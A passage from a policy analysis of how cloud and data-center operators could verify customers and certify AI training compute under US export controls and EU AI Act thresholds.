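The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers had "no way of knowing" when customers were training an AI model, and wanted them to be able to rely on customers' own certifications. Voci accepted that providers could see the amount of computation, the type of chip and the period of use, but said that they could not directly access information about customers' training and security practices. Voci's account fits better with the billing records that every cloud provider keeps. The proposal's "knowledge" requirement partly addresses the Coalition's concern, since a provider would not have to report a run it had no reason to suspect. The proposal does not address Voci's point about security practices, which every training report would have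 to cover. Voci also argued that a federal privacy law might prohibit some of the disclosures.

The department estimated the total annualized cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The upper figure is about $93,000 for each of 1,837 firms, a serious expense for a small web host but not for a company renting out 60,000 chips. The Coalition thought the department's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 to check a customer was far too low, and cited a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each review. But Fenergo, which conducted the survey, sells software for such reviews, and a bank's review covers more than a customer's identity. Voci warned the government against comparing cloud providers with banks, because cloud providers lack the international standards that banks have for identity checks.

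Both groups doubted that the checks would catch hackers, who can lie about their identity or use stolen accounts. They cited a 2023 report by the president's telecommunications advisory committee that reached the same conclusion. This is a strong objection to the rule's original purpose but a weaker one to reports on training, because a hacker might need only a few servers for an afternoon, while a large training run might need a negotiated contract for tens of thousands of chips.

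### After Executive Order 14110

Voci had asked the department to issue separate rules for the two executive orders. Separate rules would have made it easier to keep one and drop the other after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instructions to collect reports on training runs and to make foreign resellers identify their customers. The instruction to verify foreign customers came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had issued.

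According to its text, the proposed regulation implements both orders, but its formal list of legal authorities includes Executive Order 13984 and omits Executive Order 14110. The department could perhaps have argued that section 7.308 did not depend on the revoked Executive Order 14110, but this would have been awkward because the department itself attributed the training reports to that order when it explained the proposal.

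AGORA still listed the rule as proposed when it collected the text in March 2025. As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it. A proposed rule has no legal force, so providers have never had to file the certification form or the training reports. In November 2026 the department turned to export controls instead, issuing an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips that includes its own know-your-customer duties, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

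## What do US export rules now require suppliers and data centers to know about customers?

US export rules require a company that sells advanced chips to a foreign data center to find out who will rent them. Since November 19, 2026, they may also require the data center's operator to get a license before it rents large amounts of computing to companies tied to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Unlike the 2024 cloud proposal, these rules are in force, but they don't deal with AI safety, and a developer without such ties can train a model of any size without triggering them.

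BIS issues these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it put rules into effect without proposing them first. Companies may need licenses for exports from the United States, for "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and for "in-country transfers", which include changes in who uses an item, or for what, within a foreign country. Some controls depend only on where a chip is going. Controls that depend on what the recipient will do with the chip usually apply only if the supplier has "knowledge", a standard the 2024 cloud proposal also used.

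US export rules began to cover AI training for foreign customers in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. If a foreign customer trained such a model on a cloud provider's machines and then took the weights home without a license, the provider might have helped to break the law. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that providers in this position were to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and apply for a license if one was required. Billing records don't show what a customer intends to do with a model, so a provider would have depended on the customer's answer.

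Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce it, so providers never had to ask customers for the information it required. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not tell whether the parts that repeated older BIS guidance still applied. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, in November 2026.

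### What an exporter certifies about H200 chips

The closest thing to a certification duty now in force concerns sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licenses for these sales. On January 15, 2026, it published a rule (Federal Register, 2026) that replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must provide a nine-part certification. The table lists the parts and the party likely to hold the facts behind each one.

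| What the exporter must state or supply | Who probably holds the facts |
|---|---|
| The number of units sold in the United States, and the chip's specifications | Exporter |
| Evidence that the sale won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them | Exporter and its chip manufacturer |
| Evidence that exports of the chip to China and Macau are at most half of US sales, by aggregate TPP | Exporter |
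| Confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no barred party will get remote access | Buyer and the buyer's customers |
| A description of the buyer's KYC procedures | Buyer |
| A list of intended remote users from eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran | Buyer, or another party that knows the users |
| Verification that cloud customers will respect limits on trained models | The buyer's customers |
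| A description of physical security at the buyer's site | Buyer |
| Confirmation that an independent laboratory will test every shipment | Exporter and laboratory |

Five of the nine parts depend on facts that the exporter doesn't hold. The exporter must get the list of remote users from the "ultimate consignee" (the party abroad that finally receives the chips) or from anyone else in the deal who has it, and may verify the limits on trained models "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". The buyer does not have to certify anything directly to BIS.

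Suppose Nvidia sells H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai, which rents them to a start-up that trains a model. Nvidia has to verify that neither company will pass the trained weights to any user not named in the license, unless BIS authorizes it. Neither company may also give a barred party, such as a military user, remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Nvidia has no contract with the start-up and may never have heard of it. It can ask the cloud company, which can ask the start-up, but at most Nvidia can verify that somebody made a promise about what the start-up will do later.

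The limit on weights has no compute threshold, so it covers small models as well as large ones. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which transfers the weights to users whom no license could list. Read literally, the condition would require BIS's permission for each such release of a model trained on exported H200s.

BIS requires much stricter proof about the chips than about their remote users. A US-headquartered laboratory with no financial stake in any party to the sale must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country, though it may test a sample from each batch. No independent body has to confirm who the remote users are. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, by any methods it considers appropriate, but it is hard to see which methods would reveal what a start-up in Shanghai did with its model weights.

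BIS forecast 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate doesn't suggest that BIS expected exporters to investigate very thoroughly.

The January rule eased sales to users located in China and Macau, but BIS oddly kept its presumption of denial for a Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data center elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. That company could still try to rent chips there from someone else.

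### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Customers had been able to rent computing power because BIS did not regard renting as an export. In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that selling computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received the results of a computation, not the chip. An October 2023 rule restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not state whether that covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company rented.

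Businesses adapted quickly. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and data centers there rented computing to Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its response, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in mid-November 2026 and put it into force on November 19. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS collects comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts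 Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all.

The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a license to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier has knowledge that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, which include Russia, Iran and China (including Hong Kong). A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted, wherever it rents its computing.

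By the National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s or H200s have a combined rating of twelve million. It takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five racks of 72, to reach that total. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a supplier send a customer more than twice that total in a year without a license.

The threshold is also far below the ones in AI safety law. With 758 H100s running at full speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years. The rule measures how much capacity restricted companies can use, whatever they use it for, so a company running a chatbot is treated the same as one training a frontier model.

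Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which use networks to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough to link them. Large cloud providers routinely connect their sites in this way, so they may have to treat much of their foreign network as one data center. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest.

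It is less clear whether an operator must add up the capacity it provides to all restricted companies or count each company separately. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the access that all restricted companies receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as computing supplied to "a" restricted company. An operator with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 200 H100s, would be far over the threshold by WilmerHale's description and well under it by Katten's.

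### Checking the customer's customers

A supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must get information from the foreign data center about the data center's own KYC checks, keep it, and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. That is broader than the headquarters test that decides whether a license is necessary. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rules through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a start-up could move its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and keep the same shareholders.

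Under section 744.24, a data center's "declining or being unable to provide information" sufficient to verify compliance is a red flag for the supplier. The supplier is then presumed to know of a violation unless it can resolve the doubt before it ships. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, by contrast, a provider with no reason to suspect a training run had nothing to report.

The words "being unable" matter most for colocation operators. A company in Crusoe's position, but with a building in Norway instead of Texas, might know its tenant but not who rents computing from that tenant. It could fail the test even if it had nothing to hide. The supplier's obvious solution would be to insist that the operator get the information from its tenant, and the operator would then need a right to it in the lease. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026)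 warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not provide that information.

The phrase "to or for" also extends the rule to a permitted customer that trains or provides AI models for a restricted company. For example, a German AI company might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway and train a model under contract for a Chinese car maker. The operator's files would contain a German name, German owners and a German bank account, all genuine. If the supplier of the chips had knowledge of the contract, it would probably need a license.

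This part of the rule concerns the purpose of training, which identity checks don't reveal. The operator would have to ask the German company who it was training the model for and decide whether to believe the answer. The rule applies only if the supplier has knowledge, which protects a supplier that made reasonable enquiries and heard nothing suspicious but does less to help the US government find the contract.

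The presumption has a similar weakness. It applies when information is missing, so it works less reliably when the information is false. The supplier has to confirm that the data center checks its customers' ownership, but doesn't have to repeat each check. If the data center has accepted a front company's forged papers, the supplier will see a complete KYC file and may ship the chips.

The rule lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license to send specified items to certain persons or destinations, after which the company can't claim it didn't know. This could matter a great deal, because American intelligence agencies may know more about a front company than the data-center operator does.

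Unlike the January rule on H200s, section 744.24 does not require anyone to sign a certificate. It relies on KYC checks and records, which suppliers have an incentive to do properly because they are liable. It also places the duty to collect information mainly on the companies selling the hardware. There are few such companies, and a data center that wants Nvidia's next chip has a strong reason to answer Nvidia's questions.

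### Operators' own duties

Data-center operators are liable too, even if they had no part in importing the chips. For example, an operator in Thailand that bought its servers in 2024 to serve local banks would need a license to rent 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese developer. No chip would move, but BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. The rule has no exception for data centers that American companies operate abroad.

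The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, for new sales, the supplier must inform the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's authorization, and that the recipient must follow the government's KYC guidance.

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing to restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by then is apparently not enough. Any data center that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the license would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

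The second omission matters because an operator who keeps serving the same Chinese customer on the same chips has not exported anything or changed how the chips are used, so it is hard to find a regulated act that would need a license. BIS may be using the threat of future restrictions to get around this difficulty, since it can make future chips hard to get whether or not the existing service is illegal. An operator whose chips will be out of date in a few years would take that threat seriously.

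The licensing requirement has one exception. A data center may provide computing to a restricted company without a license if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products for an online retailer or videos for a social media company. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose and cannot generate new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

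The exception depends on the customer's workload. Ownership records can show that a customer is Chinese, but not that it uses its chips only to rank videos. Recommender systems also need training, and they run on the same chips as language models. A customer that ranked videos by day and trained a chatbot at night would lose the exception, and the exporter that reported the arrangement might be slow to find out. Someone has to be confident about the workload, and the operator is in a better position to know than the exporter.

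The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to prohibited users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies. Recipients in the first five countries are exempt if their headquarters or parent company is American and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the items, their TPP, the parties and the destination. These reports would show BIS where the chips went but not who used them for training.

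### Data centers inside the United States

These rules don't apply when a customer rents computing from a data center in the United States. The export regulations cover exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Texas has not left the United States. Under section 744.24, a Chinese developer could rent 60,000 H100s from a data center there without anyone needing a license. Other US laws, such as sanctions on particular companies, might still prevent the deal.

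The 2024 cloud proposal would have covered that customer but not American providers' foreign subsidiaries, which section 744.24 does cover, so the two rules would have complemented each other. With only the November rule in force, US requirements are stricter for a data center in Johor than for one in the United States, and Oracle has no duty under that rule to learn anything about OpenAI's training at Abilene.

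The difference makes some sense because the US government can get a court order against a data center in Texas and have it cut off a customer that same day. But the government would first have to know about the customer, and section 744.24 gives it no information about customers in the United States.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster both doubt parts of the rule, and much of the argument against it rests on BIS's history. After years of treating rented computing as outside its regulations, the agency advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its authority to cover foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. The bill had some bipartisan support but has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS acted without a new statute it thought it needed.

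This is awkward for BIS but doesn't settle the matter, because an agency can ask Congress to remove a doubt about its powers without conceding that it lacks them. The rule's wording also helps BIS, since section 744.24 formally requires a license for supplying hardware, not for renting it out. Export law has long restricted goods by intended use, and selling a server to a data center that will serve a restricted company resembles sales that BIS already controls. The Legal 500 concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned it.

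BIS has a weaker legal case when the chips were already abroad. When the Thai data center takes on a Chinese customer, the only new event is a rental contract, and BIS used to say it didn't regulate that service. BIS can try to regulate the rental by calling it a transfer of the chips, but a court might see this as a license requirement for cloud computing under another name. Such a ruling would leave the duties on chip sellers largely intact but remove many of those on data-center operators.

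According to WilmerHale, BIS interprets the October 2023 rule, in section 744.23, as already requiring a license to ship chips to a data center if a restricted company was its only remote user or remotely used more than half of its computing power. On this reading, suppliers have been breaking the law for three years whenever they knowingly made such shipments without a license. BIS says companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

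The 50 percent test and the new threshold cover different data centers. In this table's examples, the data center has only H100s, and its only restricted customer is one Chinese company.

| Chips in the data center | Chips the Chinese company rents | Aggregate TPP it can use | Over 12 million (since November 2026)? | Over half (since 2023, according to BIS)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | No | No |
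| 2,000 | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes | Yes |

The data center that rents 600 of its 1,000 chips to a Chinese company is below the new rule's threshold, but BIS's interpretation of the old rule suggests that its suppliers needed a license all along. The suppliers could check this only if they knew both how much computing the Chinese company rented and how much the data center had in total.

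Few suppliers seem to have understood the 2023 rule this way. The Legal 500 says that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before November 2026. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise says that companies from restricted countries had been able to rent capacity from data centers elsewhere. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". A supplier charged over a 2024 sale could cite BIS's published opinions to argue that it had no fair warning.

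A supplier that discloses past sales helps to confirm BIS's interpretation and gives the agency evidence of those sales. But if the supplier stays silent and a court later sides with BIS, it will have ignored an explicit invitation to come forward. Holland & Knight advises companies throughout the supply chain to prepare for enforcement inquiries.

### The first weeks in Malaysia

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty under section 744.24, which is unsurprising for a rule less than a month old. The first effects are visible in Malaysia, where data centers have until February to obtain licenses. On November 24, The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details from operators about their China-based customers. The ministry was still seeking clarification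 from Washington and had not sent operators an official notice.

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found the ministry's ignorance understandable because no law had required operators to disclose their customers and most were bound by confidentiality agreements. He thought colocation operators might also have little idea who ultimately used the computing. If he is right, some Malaysian data centers will be unable to give their suppliers the information that section 744.24 requires, and the suppliers will be presumed to know of violations that may not exist.

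Malaysia plans to collect some of the missing information itself. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has promised a law that will make data centers disclose their electricity consumption and how many GPUs subject to US export controls they import. He expects them to have to disclose customer information too. The government hopes to bring a data center bill to Parliament in 2027, if it approves the bill, so the law is unlikely to be ready before the US deadline in February. Tan wants the authorities to set up a confidential reporting channel first, to identify the affected data centers without exposing commercially sensitive information.

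## How can an operator tell whether a customer has crossed a compute threshold?

An operator can calculate the most computation a customer could have done on its machines, but it has to estimate how much the customer actually did. The two figures can differ by a factor of five, which matters mainly for customers near the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a formula for estimating the total:

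total operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × average share of peak achieved

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

The operator can get the first three factors from its billing records and the manufacturer's published peak speed for the chip. The fourth factor depends mostly on the customer's software. A chip often waits for data from memory or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives a usual range of 20 to 60 percent of peak for language-model training, taken from a 2022 estimate.

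Regulators also have to guess what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached. In one of its examples, the Commission takes a model's published total of 370,000 H100 hours, assumes that the chips ran at half their peak speed, and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Anyone with the customer's invoices could make the same estimate.

### A customer with 20,000 chips

A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, based on the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. That is above California's threshold of 10^26, but the likely total, at 40 percent of peak, is about 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

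The customer would have needed to reach 65 percent of peak to cross the threshold, which is above the usual range. The operator could therefore conclude that the customer probably stayed below 10^26, but could not be certain. The operator can use the same arithmetic for other customers who rent H100s for 90 days and train one model with 16-bit numbers throughout.

| H100s rented for 90 days | Did the customer reach 10^26 operations? |
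|---|---|
| Fewer than 13,000 | Impossible, even at full speed |
| 13,000 to 21,700 | Only if it exceeded 60 percent of peak |
| 21,700 to 65,000 | Depends on the customer's software |
| More than 65,000 | Yes, if it reached at least 20 percent of peak |

The earlier estimate by Heim and colleagues that such a run would take 60,000 H100s 90 days implies that the chips reach only about 22 percent of peak performance. At 40 percent, 32,500 chips would be enough to finish in the same time. An operator that used 60,000 chips as a rule of thumb would therefore miss customers who could complete the run with little more than half as many.

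The table depends on the number format, which billing records don't show. The Commission tells developers to count operations in every format equally, so the H100's doubled speed on 8-bit numbers can double the total. If the customer with 20,000 chips used 8-bit numbers throughout and still reached 40 percent of peak, its total would be about 1.2 × 10^26, over the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe 16-bit training as the industry standard, as far as companies disclose it, and 8-bit training as promising. When a chip uses several formats, they recommend using the peak speed for the smallest one, which may overstate the total but won't understate it. An operator that followed this advice for all its customers would have to halve every chip count in the table.

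The operator's task is easier if the threshold is low. The customer with 20,000 chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 in about 15 days at 40 percent of peak. Over the full 90 days, even 7 percent of peak would be enough, so the operator would need to know almost nothing about the software. But a low threshold covers many more customers. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 because they thought the lower one would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

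### Limits on capacity and limits on total operations

The US export rule of November 2026 sets a limit on capacity, 12 million aggregate TPP, instead of on total operations. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to the National Law Review, so 758 of them exceed the limit. At full speed, those chips would take five months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and more than four years to reach 10^26. At 40 percent of peak, they would take about 13 months to reach the first and more than ten years to reach the second.

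TPP has the advantage that the number format doesn't affect it. A chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits gets the same rating.

A limit on capacity restricts how fast a customer can compute, while a limit on total operations restricts how much computing it can do overall. The next table applies three limits to four customers, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 percent of peak performance. The first limit comes from the export rule, which covers only restricted companies. The second is 10^20 operations a second, the speed California's SB 1047 used to define a computing cluster, applied here to the customer's share of the chips.

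| Customer | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 10^20 operations a second? | Likely total | Over 10^26 in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for a year | No | No | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| 1,000 H100s for 30 days | Yes | No | 1 × 10^24 | No |
| 50,000 H100s for 120 days | Yes | No | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 120,000 H100s for 10 days | Yes | Yes | 4 × 10^25 | No |

A customer who rents 50,000 chips for four months probably does five times as much computation as one who rents 120,000 chips for ten days. But only the second customer is over the export limit, and only the second would be included under SB 1047's limit.

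A customer could also stay under the export limit and reach 10^26 by training very slowly. Erben and colleagues say that the largest runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to exceed a year. To reach 10^26 in a year at 40 percent of peak, a customer would need about 8,000 H100s, more than ten times the export limit. A capacity limit that low would therefore miss almost nobody who trained a frontier model at a single operator, but it would also cover a great many customers who trained no such model.

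Capacity is also easier to certify, because the operator knows it on the day it signs the contract. Total compute keeps growing while the customer uses the chips, and customers extend their rentals. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their total before the main training run starts, notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise keep monitoring it. An operator could likewise calculate the maximum compute possible under the contract and recalculate it with each extension.

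### What counts as training

An operator could not determine the legal total even by counting every operation on the chips it rents out. Under the AI Act, the total is the "cumulative" computation used for training. The Commission's general rule is that developers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Work on the rented chips | Does the Commission expect developers to count it? |
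|---|---|
| The main training run | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that adjust the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing the model for abilities or weaknesses | No |
| Experiments that contribute only lessons for the researchers | No |
| Training a separate "reward model" to score the main model's answers | No |
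| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to improve the model at a particular job. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to how well it did. Synthetic data is training material written by a model. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100, but it need not count that compute if it instead publishes the samples for anyone to use, even though the chips did the same work.

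Some training consists mostly of running the model, much as a company does when it serves users. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, some 500 times fewer. They would count both toward the threshold. Language models now learn partly by similar methods, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the computation for its R1 model after the main training run.

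Failed runs can make a large difference. If the customer with 20,000 chips abandoned a run after two weeks and started again, it would have spent about 10^25 operations on the failed run, as much as the entire European threshold, and the operator would have billed for those two weeks as usual. Erben and colleagues would leave out such "discarded branches". The guidelines exclude exploratory research but have no explicit rule for a full-scale run that fails. Under the general rule, the developer could probably exclude the run if it kept nothing from the failed model.

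Experts can also disagree about what should count toward the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, although they acknowledged that the Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation. The Commission counts that compute if the developer keeps the data private. The Commission's guidelines are not binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Someone who certified a total near the threshold could therefore follow the guidelines and still be wrong in law.

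A customer may also start from a model that somebody else trained. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Erben and colleagues put the main training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a customer would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 operations modifying it to take on those duties. To apply that test, the operator would need to know which model the customer started from and how much computation went into training it.

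Many customers also use one rental for both training and serving their users. If the customer with 20,000 chips used half of them to run a chatbot, its likely training total would fall from 6 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25, but the invoice would look the same. Erben and colleagues say that software cannot separate two programs' use of a shared chip. A developer could run training and serving on separate machines, but Erben and colleagues warn that this may slow communication between the chips.

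### Checking a developer's figure

A developer can calculate its total in a second way, from the model. For most large language models, each parameter (one of the numbers the model learns) takes about six operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Two of the six produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to correct it. The estimate is therefore:

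total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that this shortcut gave a result only about 6 percent lower than a more detailed calculation did. The operator normally knows neither number, and developers often treat both as trade secrets.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report totals from both methods, so that a regulator can compare them. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence that the developer broke the rules. That seems very lenient, since they also say that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. They propose combining the two estimates into one figure, but they recommend the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex.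 The choice makes little difference when the estimates are close, but a certification form would have to specify one.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25 and crossed the threshold.

The main weakness in comparing the two estimates is that the developer supplies both. A dishonest developer could choose false inputs that agree, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore suggest that regulators also ask cloud providers for data. That data would give only an upper bound on the size of the training run, and it would be worth less as a check if the provider and the developer had close ties or were the same company. Heim co-wrote the study, so its support for using cloud providers is not independent of his earlier work.

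Getting the data would be harder than using it. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand the data, and about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for the data as proof of compliance. Honest developers would have a reason to take part, but a developer that had understated its total compute would not ask for the data.

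That problem is worse for runs that developers don't declare, because there is no figure to check. For these, the study suggests know-your-customer checks, a register of large computing clusters, whistleblower protection, and a search for models that perform better than their declared computation would explain.

### Three rules for a certificate

A legislature could require an operator to certify the maximum possible compute, the compute it measured, or the customer's own figure. If the customer with 20,000 chips used 16-bit numbers, reached 40 percent of peak, and spent three-quarters of its computation on work that counts as training, its actual training compute would be about 4.6 × 10^25 operations.

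| What the operator certifies | Figure in this case | Whom the rule wrongly includes | Whom the rule wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible compute | 1.5 × 10^26, or 3.1 × 10^26 at the 8-bit peak | Customers with slow software, and those who did little training | Customers using 8-bit numbers, if the operator assumed 16-bit |
| Measured compute | 6 × 10^25 | Customers who used the chips for much besides training | Customers whose speed or number format the operator misjudged |
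| Customer's own figure | 4.6 × 10^25, if honest | Customers who counted too much | Customers who lied or left out work that counts |

All three rules would also miss a customer who split a run between operators.

An operator can use its own records alone to certify the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed, and the errors are predictable. Customers usually reach 20 to 60 percent of peak, so the maximum is between 1.7 and 5 times what they actually performed. A rule set at a maximum of 10^26 could therefore include customers who performed as few as 2 × 10^25 operations. A legislature could raise the limit to a maximum of 2.5 × 10^26, which corresponds to 10^26 at 40 percent of peak, but customers who reached 60 percent could then perform nearly 1.5 × 10^26 operations without any operator having to report them.

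An operator could measure the compute a customer uses, but it would have to inspect the customer's use of the machines closely, and the total would still include tests, abandoned experiments and chatbot traffic. Only the customer knows what each part of the work was for, so its own figure could match the legal definition exactly. But an operator that forwards this figure without checking it provides no independent verification.

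The best arrangement is probably for the operator to certify the maximum for every customer above a set level, and for the customer to declare its own total. The authority could then divide the declared total by the maximum to find the claimed share of peak. In this example the share is 30 percent, which is unremarkable. If the customer had declared 10^25, the share would be about 7 percent, and the authority would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

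The check would catch only large understatements, because the share of peak performance that customers usually reach varies widely. A customer that rented 40,000 H100s for 90 days and reached 60 percent of peak would have performed about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If it declared half that amount, which is below the threshold, it would appear to have reached an ordinary 30 percent. The operator's certificate of the maximum would be accurate, but it would not reveal the understatement.

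## What can an operator see of the work a customer runs?

An operator can learn a good deal about what a customer's chips are doing without reading the customer's code or data. Training a large model makes thousands of chips work in step, which creates patterns in network traffic and power use. How much of this the operator can see depends mostly on what the customer has rented.

To catch the customer with 40,000 H100s that declared half its computation, an operator would need more than invoices. It would have a better chance if it could also tell training from other work and see how hard the chips were running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers about the technical data they collect. Providers already record power consumption and traffic between machines to keep their services running well, and some also record how busy each chip's processors and memory are. By design,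 they typically can't see the customer's code or data.

### How a training run differs from other work

A training run proceeds in steps that last about a second each. In every step, each chip processes its share of the data, the chips exchange the corrections they have calculated, and all of them update the model. The next step can't begin until the slowest chip has finished.

The number of linked chips is the easiest signal to read. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that a customer asking for tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network was much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. Serving a finished model takes far fewer chips per copy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports running a 229-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia B200s. A company with millions of users needs many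 copies, but the copies exchange little data with one another. A big scientific simulation can also occupy thousands of linked chips, so the count alone can't show that a customer is training a model.

Traffic between machines helps more in recognising training. The training software divides the work among the chips once, at the start of a run, so the same chips exchange data in the same pattern for weeks. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds of exchange. When several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, they combine their corrections in large bursts at the end of every step. When the model's layers sit on different machines, those machines pass intermediate results along in smaller messages of equal size. Heim and colleagues also expect little traffic to or from the internet during a run, whereas a chatbot exchanges messages with its users all day.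 Simulations have regular internal traffic too, though often each machine exchanges data mainly with those working on neighbouring parts of the problem.

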